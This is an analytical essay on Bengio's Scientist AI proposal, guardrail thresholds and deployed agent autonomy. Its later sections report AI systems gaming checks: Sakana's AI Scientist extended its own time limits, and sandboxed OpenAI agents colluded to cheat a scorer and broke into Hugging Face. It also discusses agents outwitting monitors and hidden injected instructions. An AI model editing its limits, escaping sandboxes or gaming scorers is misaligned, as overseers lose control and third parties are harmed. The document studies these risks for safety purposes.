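The verified facts come mostly from mathematics and computing. Their main purpose is to teach the predictor to use one wording for how things are and another for what someone said. Users can then use the factual wording to ask about other subjects, such as a politician's intentions, even if the data contain only claims about those intentions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the method would not work without any verified facts.

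Generalizing from theorems to politicians' claims is hard. To help the predictor do this, the design requires it to estimate the probability that X is true whenever it explains why somebody claimed X. Bengio and colleagues argue that facts usually explain claims better than other claims do. If a drug lowers blood pressure, that one fact can explain thousands of reports by different people in different languages.

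They treat this as an assumption that experiments should test. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, and Bengio (2025) named the risk that the unobserved statements drift from their ordinary meaning. The risk seems greatest where nearly everyone shares the same mistake, because "X is true" and "people believe X" would then predict almost the same records and be hard to tell apart.

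### One right answer for every question

Training aims at what statisticians call the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement after one has updated some starting probabilities on all the available data. Bengio and colleagues write it as

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

Here *y* is the statement, *x* is the context, and *D*ₙ is the dataset of *n* records. The prior, *P*₀, gives the starting probabilities and should favour simpler explanations. *P*ₙ is the posterior, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the trained predictor's estimate of it.

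Suppose the prior probability that a new drug works is 10%. Its manufacturer announces that it works, which the manufacturer would do 95% of the time if it worked and 90% of the time if it didn't. The posterior is then

0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.105

The announcement is very weak evidence. An independent trial then reports success, which would happen 80% of the time if the drug worked and 5% of the time if it didn't. This raises the probability that the drug works from 10.5% to about 65%. If a thousand websites then copy the manufacturer's announcement, the probability should stay at 65%, because they would have copied it whether or not the drug worked. A system that only learned to continue text would have seen a thousand more sentences praising the drug, which could make it more likely to praise the drug too.

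Current language models do better than this comparison suggests. Bengio conceded to 80,000 Hours that they mostly reject conspiracy theories, but said they still absorb biases that most of the population shares.

Nobody can calculate *P*ₙ exactly, because the world has too many possible explanations. Training minimises a loss *J*(*Q*), which is zero only if *Q* matches *P*ₙ on every question. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer generates a few relevant statements, such as the steps of a proof. The predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true, and the system averages its answers over several such sets of statements. Users can read the statements. Bengio thinks this structured reasoning could make Scientist AI more capable than today's models, but there is no experimental evidence for that yet.

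### Training that ignores consequences

An oracle rewarded for its future accuracy could gain by misleading people now. As Bengio pointed out to 80,000 Hours, the world would be much easier to predict if people killed each other.

The counterfactual oracle avoids this by scoring only answers that nobody reads. Scientist AI goes further by fixing all the data before training starts and scoring the predictor only on how well it explains them. Its developers may not choose between versions based on what happened after people used them. They can add later observations of its answers' effects to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

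The 2026 paper formally defines consequence invariance in terms of relabelling possible futures while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as by swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats the relabelled predictor exactly as it treated the original. A training rule that favoured predictors for making heads come up would fail, because invariance would require it to favour the relabelled predictors equally for making tails come up.

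Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect with a marker that moves left or right along a number line. Published forecasts influence its direction. Suppose that at position *z* the predictor gives a probability of ½ + *b*(*z*) that the marker will move right. If left and right are otherwise interchangeable, a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*)

Any push to the right at −3 must therefore come with an equal push to the left at +3. This means the forecasts cannot steer the marker to +5 from every starting point, which would require a push to the right at both −3 and +3. They could still steer it to 0, since pushing towards 0 from both sides satisfies the equation.

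Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also say the protection's strength depends on how many suitable symmetries the world has, but they don't analyse how many there are. That could be a serious limitation. Heads and tails are interchangeable, but it is hard to think of a symmetry that swaps a future in which people control AI with one in which they don't.

A company could also easily break the condition without changing the training code. Suppose it trains five predictors correctly, releases them all, and keeps the one whose users renew their subscriptions most often. It has then selected a predictor for its effect on people.

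### Putting the actions in separate code

The predictor only returns probabilities. A scaffold that people can read and audit does everything else, such as searching a database or deciding whether to release an answer.

The scaffold can also handle self-fulfilling forecasts. It queries the predictor for what would happen if the system published a particular number, and searches for a number that would still be right after publication. In the earlier example of a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each have come true if published. The scaffold could choose 10% because it leads to the least harm. It would be openly steering events, but by a written rule that people can inspect and change.

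A guardrail is a system that estimates the risk of an output or action and blocks it if the risk exceeds a threshold. In LawZero's design, the same predictor can serve as the guardrail by estimating how likely a particular harm would be if the action went ahead. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty, and the surrounding software compares these estimates with set limits before allowing the installation. The paper recommends adding other checks that are at least partly independent of the predictor.

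### Choosing a harm threshold

A guardrail lets some harm through even when its predictions are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a company's agents propose 100,000 actions a month, of which 45 would cause serious harm. Suppose also that exactly 1% of the actions the predictor rates at 1% risk would be harmful, and likewise for every other rating. These figures are invented, but as in many real safety problems, harm is rare and most actions look safe.

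| Estimated probability of harm | Actions | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90,000 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 9 |
| 1% | 900 | 9 |
| 10% | 90 | 9 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 |

The company must choose the level at which the guardrail blocks an action.

| Block at or above | Actions blocked | Harms prevented | False alarms | Harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 | 36 |
| 10% | 100 | 18 | 82 | 27 |
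| 1% | 1,000 | 27 | 973 | 18 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 36 | 9,964 | 9 |

Each step down the table prevents nine more harms but adds a rapidly growing number of false alarms. If a false alarm causes a loss of *F* hours and a missed harm a loss of *L* hours, blocking an action is worthwhile when its probability of harm is above *F* / (*F* + *L*). For *F* = 1 and *L* = 500, that is about 0.2%. Of the thresholds in the table, 1% then gives the lowest total loss, at 9,973 hours, compared with 13,582 at 10% and 14,464 at 0.1%. Bengio considers the choice of threshold a decision for society, because it depends on how much risk people will accept.

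LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor's training, since honesty is supposed to make it both accurate and safe. But a company using the guardrail would still have to trade safety against getting things done, and competition might tempt it to raise the threshold.

The 2026 paper measures risk slightly differently, as the increase in the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer rather than withholding it. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase is at least α. Raising the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1% increases the log-odds by about 2.3, while raising it from 50% to 60% increases them by only about 0.4.

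With α set at 1, the guardrail would therefore block the first answer and release the second, even though the second adds about eleven times as much risk in percentage points. Designers would need a much lower α, or an additional limit, where the background risk is high. The method also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option, which might not be true if a hospital is asking about a patient who has stopped breathing.

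### When to trust a confident answer

The argument that the predictor will be accurate starts with the labels, which give training a well-defined target even when people's claims contradict each other. The predictor then learns from the unobserved facts to estimate what is true as well as what people say. With enough computing power, *Q* approaches *P*ₙ, and confident mistakes become rare. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that Scientist AI should therefore become safer with more computing power, whereas current systems tend to become more prone to deception.

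To define a confident mistake, choose a small number ρ, such as 0.1. The predictor makes one if *Q* is above 1 − ρ/2 (95%) while *P*ₙ is below 1 − ρ (90%), or if *Q* is below ρ/2 (5%) while *P*ₙ is above ρ (10%). In either case, *Q* and *P*ₙ differ by more than ρ/2. If *Q* converges on *P*ₙ, the share of questions where they differ by that much shrinks to zero.

The proof is correct, but it assumes the difficult part, which is that training makes *Q* converge on *P*ₙ for the questions people ask. It also doesn't rule out confident mistakes on rare questions. These mistakes would matter less if questions arrived at random, but attackers look for rare questions.

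Bengio's talk describes a system that sorts statements into true, false and unknown. Its confident answers are trustworthy, at least in the limit of enough data and computing power, but an answer of "unknown" conveys little because the system may return it for something it could have worked out. Future harm is rarely certain, but one can ask whether its probability under the posterior lies between, say, 0.90 and 0.95. That question has a definite answer, although finding it may take a lot of computing.

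A predictor is honest here if its predictions match what the data support, but the data can be inadequate. If nothing in the data indicates that two harmless-looking chemicals react violently, an honest predictor may well give a low probability of an explosion.

### The safety bound

Even if *P*ₙ is a safe target, training might produce a dangerous predictor on the way there. To limit this risk, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into loss bands. Predictors in the same band have nearly the same loss *J*, so they are about equally far from the target overall. The 2026 paper's main theorem, in slightly simplified notation, is

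νₜ(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *t* | The training step |
| νₜ | The probability distribution over the predictors that training could have produced by step *t*, given its random elements |
| *H* | The harmful event that the designers want to prevent |
| *A* | The largest acceptable increase in the log-odds of *H* over the whole deployment |
| Dangerous | Raises the log-odds of *H* by more than *A*, even behind the guardrail, compared with a system that never answers |
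| *R* | The largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's connections are random |
| *C* | The largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction in any band |

Before training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most *R*. Training multiplies that fraction by at most *C*, so afterward it is at most *C* × *R*. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is a weighted average across the bands, so it is also at most *C* × *R*. If *R* is one in a trillion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If *C* is a trillion, the theorem still holds but is uninformative, because every probability is at most 1.

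The argument therefore depends on *C* and *R* being small. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because consequence invariance removes any direct training signal towards harmful predictors. They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In his talk, Bengio compared this to winning a game of Go by luck. If only one move in a hundred is good enough and a player needs about a hundred such moves, random play succeeds with a probability of 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

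The 2026 paper applies the same idea to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000 errors.

### Errors with a common cause

That last figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose one predictor in a thousand treats any message in a soothing tone as harmless. If the chatbot writes in a soothing tone, this single flaw could produce all 10,000 errors, and the dangerous fraction would be about one in a thousand.

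Bengio and colleagues state that the number is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. They accept that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors barely affect the loss. But they reply that training would tend to correct a systematic flaw, because it gives substantial weight to questions about harm and penalises answers that conflict with each other or change when someone rewords the question. This is plausible for an obvious flaw like the soothing tone, but less so for one that the training questions miss.

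Another worry is that the network could develop an internal goal-seeking process even though nothing in training rewards it. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a process would have to either show up in the Explainer's statements or cause a long series of coordinated errors, so the argument again depends on how rare those errors are. They acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, so its explanations may be incomplete.

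They propose testing the theory by training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, while finding none would be weaker evidence in its favor, since the search might have missed them.

### Assumptions and exclusions

The safety case needs all of the following to hold:

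- Dangerous predictors are rare in every loss band.
- Training doesn't make them much more common within a band.
- Training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, and it includes enough questions about harm.
- Nobody has rigged the prior or the data so that honest answers lead to harm.
- A guardrail that used the exact posterior would keep the total risk below *A* over the whole deployment.

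The last assumption is stronger than it looks, because limiting the risk of each action does not by itself limit their combined risk. In the guardrail example, each of the 90,000 safest-looking actions had only a 0.01% chance of causing harm, but together they caused nine harms.

Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, and agents built on top of the predictor, and they leave attacks through adversarial questions and interactions between several predictors to future work. These exclusions are reasonable in a paper about hidden goals, but they cover much of what could go wrong in practice. For example, an honest predictor would still help a speculator find out which rumour would ruin a bank. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small group using AI to seize power is probably now a more likely catastrophe than a loss of control over AI, partly because he sees a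 way to prevent loss of control.

### The classifier that plays chess

A commenter on the forum post announcing Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal objected that the proposal distinguishes too sharply between agents and non-agents. One could train a classifier to grade chess moves. A program that then plays whichever move gets the best grade turns the classifier into a chess player without changing anything inside it.

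A reply in the same discussion, offered as its writer's own view rather than Bengio's, described agency as a spectrum. At one end is a system that takes many actions a second for years and learns from a company's share price. At the other is a system whose training depends only on its outputs, not on their effects. The writer thought either could become an agent, and the first almost certainly would if it worked well, but the second would not have to. The commenter agreed that agency was a spectrum and that the proposal moved in the right direction, but doubted that its safeguards would hold against superhuman capabilities.

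Bengio and colleagues (2026) largely accept the chess objection. They say that a scaffold and a predictor together may form an agent even if the predictor isn't one. But the objection doesn't establish that the predictor has a goal. A chess predictor can identify the move most likely to make White win and the move most likely to make White lose equally well, so one program could use it to play brilliantly and another to lose as quickly as possible, with the program supplying the goal in each case.

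An agent that had learned to want victory would be much harder to redirect than the predictor. This difference suggests that the design is coherent, but it also counts against the design's stability, because anyone with access to the predictor can write a program that redirects it.

### Too late, or too expensive

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. In the interview, Bengio said that in LawZero's preparatory work, openly available language models scored lower on benchmarks after researchers trained them a little further on almost any data. He suspects the models' developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. The drop in scores makes it harder to measure whether training for honesty reduces a model's capability, but it isn't evidence for or against Scientist AI.

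LawZero plans two kinds of test. The first is to train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion adjustable connections, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The second is to train a large existing model further with the Scientist AI method and see whether deception declines during this training. The second is much cheaper for a model of a useful size, but the safety argument doesn't cover it, because that argument requires a predictor that did not start out as a language model. The first useful version may therefore lack the mathematical guarantee.

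Bengio expects a full-scale model to cost billions of dollars. LawZero launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and Bengio hoped to raise hundreds of millions from governments. He agreed with his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that a guardrail as capable as the agent it monitors would roughly double computing costs. He thinks a guardrail could be smaller because it specialises in predicting harm, but warns that an agent could outwit a less intelligent monitor. A company would have to find out how small the guardrail could be and still work.

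He responds to the general complaint about cost by saying that Scientist AI can use the same networks and most of the same methods as current systems, so only the data labels and the training objective need to change. LawZero intends to produce a rough guardrail first and pursue the stronger guarantees later, so that a guardrail is available whenever it becomes necessary.

Wiblin made the case for working on existing systems instead. If simple fixes could reduce the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, they would achieve four times as much as eliminating the remaining 10%. Bengio replied that people should do both, since he considers even a 1% chance of everyone dying unacceptable. This is convincing while LawZero's budget is a tiny fraction of what the AI companies spend. The decision would be harder if Scientist AI needed billions of dollars and many of the best safety researchers.

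### Turning the predictor into an agent

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero wants to follow the guardrail with an agent that has the same kind of safety guarantee. He said his earlier presentations had focused too much on predictors without agency, when the world is demanding agents.

In the basic method, the system uses the predictor to estimate the probability that each possible action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then takes the action with the highest probability. The predictor would learn about actions from records of what people and other agents have done and what happened next, so it would not need to try things out for a reward.

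A predictor could learn about causes from passive observation because its data would include the results of many past experiments. Such evidence matters when, for example, ice cream sales and drownings rise together, since it takes an experiment or some background knowledge to tell that neither causes the other. When a new experiment is needed, the predictor could estimate which one would reduce uncertainty the most, and people or a guarded agent could carry it out.

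The main danger is that an agent searching for effective actions can also find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly accepts one harmful plan in a thousand. If an agent tries a thousand different harmful plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance would probably be higher for an agent that learned from its rejections.

Bengio's solution is to train a single network jointly to choose actions and estimate harm. The system would also estimate how reliable each of its probabilities is, and training would keep the agent away from actions where the harm estimate is uncertain. This should help when the system can recognise that an estimate is doubtful, but not when it is confidently wrong. Sharing a network could also give both abilities the same blind spots. Bengio says the mathematics extends to such agents, but the published theorem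 doesn't cover them. LawZero described them in July 2026 as a direction of current research, and Bengio expects the agent to take years rather than months to develop.

If it works, the agent would keep only part of the 2025 plan's original restriction, which limited both what the system could do and what goals it could have. The agent would regain the ability to act, and it would pursue goals over many steps. Those goals could come only from users' instructions and readable code, never from the side effects of training. That would be a considerable achievement, because hidden goals are the hardest to find and correct. But people would no longer make each decision, and a badly chosen goal would again be dangerous even if everyone could read it.

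An agent of this kind could still lower a hospital's recorded infection rate by running fewer tests. The predictor could correctly predict that patients would suffer and doctors would object, but the agent would take this into account only if somebody had included those questions in the safety goal.

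## How deployed systems compare with the restricted designs

Nobody has yet built a full-scale Scientist AI, but every AI product already limits agency in some way. A chatbot without tools can only write. A driverless car acts continuously, but only by steering, braking and accelerating. The table compares five kinds of system on the four things designers can restrict. One of them, The AI Scientist, is a program from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that uses language models to come up with research ideas, run experiments on a computer and write the papers.

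| System | Outputs | Who carries out its proposals | What training rewards | Running time and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | Text | The reader | People's approval and checkable answers | One conversation |
| Coding agent that asks for approval | Text, changes to files, commands | The agent, once the user agrees | The same, plus finished programming tasks | Minutes or hours, with files that last |
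| Long-running team of agents | The same, plus messages between agents | The agents, while people look in now and then | The same as for the coding agent | Days, with shared notes and files |
| The AI Scientist | Code, experiments and papers | The system runs the experiments, and people decide what to do with the papers | Whatever its developers rewarded in the language model inside it | A whole research project, with a record of earlier ideas |
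| Driverless car | Steering, braking, acceleration | The car | Driving well by its developers' measures | Hours of trips, each to a new destination |

The training column hardly varies across the first four rows because these systems usually run on the same kind of language model. Companies publish few details of their training, but reinforcement learning on approval and on checkable results is standard. Training on approval does not meet LawZero's condition of consequence invariance, so the chatbot is an oracle only in its outputs.

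A driverless car has a great deal of autonomy but very few affordances. Its mistakes can kill people, but they are limited to what a car can do, since it can't send an e-mail or hire anyone. The mistakes of a team of coding agents are much harder to predict, because the team can act on almost anything that runs on a computer.

Some restrictions are also weaker than they look because the restricted system can rewrite them. Sakana AI reported in 2024 that when The AI Scientist's experiments ran over their time limit, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

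### One model in several rows

The same model often appears in several rows of the table. Anthropic's Claude answers questions in a chat window, asks before it changes files in Claude Code, and ran in about 50 automated workflows when Sumner rewrote Bun. One company's model can also run in another company's scaffold. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested both GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and tested another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, in Claude Code.

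A user can also move from one row to another by changing a setting. By default, Claude Code asks for approval of each action. A post on Anthropic's engineering blog compares this default with two alternatives. The first is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage the agent's tools can do. It is safe but takes work to maintain, because users have to configure it for each new capability, and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation. The second is to turn off every permission prompt, which needs no maintenance but offers no protection. The default prompts fall between the two in effort and safety, but users accept 93% of them.

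That figure doesn't by itself mean that users have stopped reading, since careful and careless reviewers can have similar approval rates.

Anthropic has also introduced an "auto mode", in which software decides whether to block an action. Willison considers it better than constant prompts, since people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't behave safely. He notes that it would have failed to block the action in 11% of cases, and he worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. Auto mode puts a kind of guardrail into commercial use, but without the guarantees that LawZero hopes to prove.

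Claude and GPT-6 can therefore each be a tool or an agent, depending on the product and sometimes on a setting the user can change. This makes restricted designs less stable, because all the restrictions except the one on training are imposed outside the model, where they are easy to remove.

### Tasks that would take a person a day

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of what agents can do without help. It has skilled people attempt a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that relates each AI agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. In a simple version of the formula, an agent with a horizon of *h* hours completes a task that takes a person *t* hours with probability

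*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For illustration, take β = 1 and a horizon of 27 hours. The agent then completes 90% of three-hour tasks, 75% of nine-hour tasks and 25% of 81-hour tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

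METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent working at five times human speed would finish a task that takes a person 27 hours in about 5.4 hours. The human times come from skilled contractors who are new to the project, so someone who already knows the code might need much less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most real work lacks.

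Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for failed human attempts and uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

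Naam (2026) objects more harshly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside the companies. At a success rate of 80%, he estimates that the horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its employees' work, and 41 times as long as Google found. The ratios are rough because his benchmark figures are extrapolations from an index of many tests. But even if he is wrong by a factor of five, real work is much harder for agents than METR's tasks. This gives companies a reason unrelated to safety to keep people involved, though that reason will weaken as the agents improve.

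### How much freedom users give

The *AI Agent Index*, a survey by researchers at several universities, covers 30 prominent agents and grades their autonomy on a five-level scale similar to that of Feng and colleagues. Its latest edition, for 2025, places chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5, where the user has little chance to intervene once a task has begun. Agents for businesses operate at level 1 or 2 while staff are designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once in use. A customer who watched every step of an agent's design might therefore see very few of the decisions the agent makes in use.

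Developers released or substantially upgraded 24 of the 30 agents in 2024 and 2025, and many newer ones have appeared since, but safety documentation has lagged behind. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents have published safety assessments, according to heise online's *AI agents*, and the developers of 25 of the 30 published no internal safety test results. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* adds that only four agents have their own system card, a formal document on the agent's behaviour and risks. A document about the underlying model is a poor substitute because it can't cover restrictions specific to the product.

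Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions, gives the most detailed figures on how much autonomy users allow. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

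Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and actively monitor instead. This is plausible, but users' reasons for interrupting Claude give it only modest support. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some happened because users had what they needed. Stopping an action that looked dangerous was not among the common reasons. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

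The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came partly from people choosing to grant more autonomy and not only from more capable agents. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

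Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 80% came from agents with some kind of safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved somewhere. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. People were least involved in the most complex tasks, where their involvement would have been most useful. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or hunting for unknown security flaws.

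Claude made these classifications from single actions, without seeing the surrounding work, so they are fairly uncertain. Almost half the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo, so a hospital could not assume that its own agents would be equally harmless.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This is encouraging for restricted designs because designers can evidently train an agent to hand some decisions back. However, these counts don't show whether it asks at the right moments, and a system that decides when to consult people has more autonomy than one that must always do so.

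### Answers that need no trust

People can get a lot out of an AI system by asking it only for answers, provided they can check them. Some answers are far easier to check than to find. Factoring 8,051 by hand takes a while, but confirming that it equals 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. That check works equally well whether the factors came from an honest oracle, a deceptive one or a lucky guess.

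Mathematicians can check proofs in this way with Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. A small program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have recently solved important open problems, and some of the solutions have machine-checked proofs. In September 2026, OpenAI released a formal proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down after a finite time. The question was one of the Millennium Prize problems. Another formal proof settled a conjecture about percolation, the mathematics of how a liquid spreads through a random network of channels. Some of the people who prompted the agents had no formal training in mathematics.

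A reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can rely on the checker's yes-or-no result without reading the proof. The reader then receives even less information than Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle would give, and the method works no matter how deceptive the prover is.

The reader still has to check the theorem's statement. Suppose someone asks for a proof of the famous conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but carelessly defines a prime as any whole number above 1. The proof is then trivial, because every such number *n* is 2 + (*n* − 2). Lean would accept it, but the conjecture would remain unproved. A true theorem could also be harmful, for example if its proof contained a fast method for breaking a widely used cipher.

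*TheoPhysEval* tested something close to answer-only use in physics. Specialists contributed 50 unpublished research calculations that a world expert could typically do in a day or less. One is to calculate when information starts to emerge from a particular kind of black hole. A physicist who had already published a similar calculation took about a day to adapt it. Chandra and colleagues turned every answer into hard-to-guess numbers and compared them with the specialists' solutions.

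Each agent attempted the whole set twice, once with web search and once without.

| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's answers cost less than $3 each on average. With web search, it failed only one problem, which asked for an equation that produces a given curve and which no other model solved. The specialists first marked several more of its answers wrong, but later found that the mistakes were in their own solutions.

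The last column is more relevant to restricting a system's outputs. Cutting off internet access lowered the combined score from 177 to 174 out of 250, well within the noise of a single run. The models had apparently memorised so much of the literature that they seldom needed to look things up. A laboratory could therefore disconnect its AI system from the internet and lose very little, at least for calculations like these.

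But internally, these systems worked as agents. The user submitted a question and received a number. In between, the agent wrote programs, ran them, read the results and tried again, for up to eight hours on most problems. With web search, GPT-6 Astra processed about 750,000 tokens (fragments of words) per problem, of which it wrote only about 18,000. Nearly all the rest was material that the scaffold fed into the model. The people who ran these agents got the benefit of an oracle only by confining a working agent. Chandra and colleagues didn't test models without tools, so their results support answer-only *use* of AI much more than answer-only *systems*.

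Physics answers are also harder to check than proofs. The specialists could grade the numbers because they already had solutions, and some of those were wrong. A physicist with a new question has no solution to compare against and may have to redo the calculation. *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems, points out that a matching number doesn't show that the argument behind it is valid.

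### Work without an answer key

AI tends to progress faster where its answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can verify answers automatically and so use them for reinforcement learning. This mostly favors restricted designs, since AI is strongest in subjects where people can check its answers and so have less need to trust it.

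The results are much weaker where quality is a matter of judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models real tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

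They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That is a problem for Drexler's competing services, which are supposed to criticise each other's work.

METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

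Chandra and colleagues describe the same limits from experience. They think agents lack physicists' taste in problems, tend to focus on dull details when asked for new problems, and aren't good at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when the first proves too hard. They admit they can't quantify this.

For now, research would lose little if people chose the questions and AI did the calculations, because people are still better at choosing. This suggests restricted designs can be useful, but only while people keep this advantage. If agents learn to pick good questions, keeping that decision for people will start to hold research back, and Gwern's argument about competition will apply to research directors as it already does to traders.

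### The break-in at Hugging Face

A sandboxed agent is only as safe as its sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult cybersecurity test, with each meant to work alone in its own sandbox. Some found a way to communicate, and a large group went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

OpenAI invited outside investigators to reconstruct the events of one week. METR and the safety group Redwood Research jointly produced the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, within four hours agents had found a way to cheat throughout the test. They then worked together for days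 to get the scoring system to accept the cheating, and the attack grew out of that effort.

METR judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, rather than getting the answers. This is roughly what one would expect from implicit agency. If developers reward a model thousands of times for satisfying an automatic scorer, it may well come to treat the scorer as what matters, even on a test that won't affect its training. The investigators could read the agents' messages and reasoning, which is better evidence than most accounts of motive have, though written reasoning doesn't always match what drives a model's behaviour.

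OpenAI learned only a week later that its agents had breached Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hacking was the agents' assigned task, so we can't infer from the incident how often a coding agent in an office would do anything similar. The incident does show that putting agents in separate sandboxes is not enough to keep them separate.

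### Which restrictions would have mattered

A complete barrier between the agents and the internet would have prevented the attack, whatever the agents were trying to do. OpenAI had tried to restrict their outputs, but the restriction had gaps. In the half of *TheoPhysEval* without web search, an automated check of the records found no agent that had escaped its sandbox, but a physics calculation gives an agent little reason to try. Stronger isolation probably offers the most protection for the effort, since it doesn't depend on understanding the agents' goals. But no one can be sure it will contain agents that are unusually good at finding software flaws.

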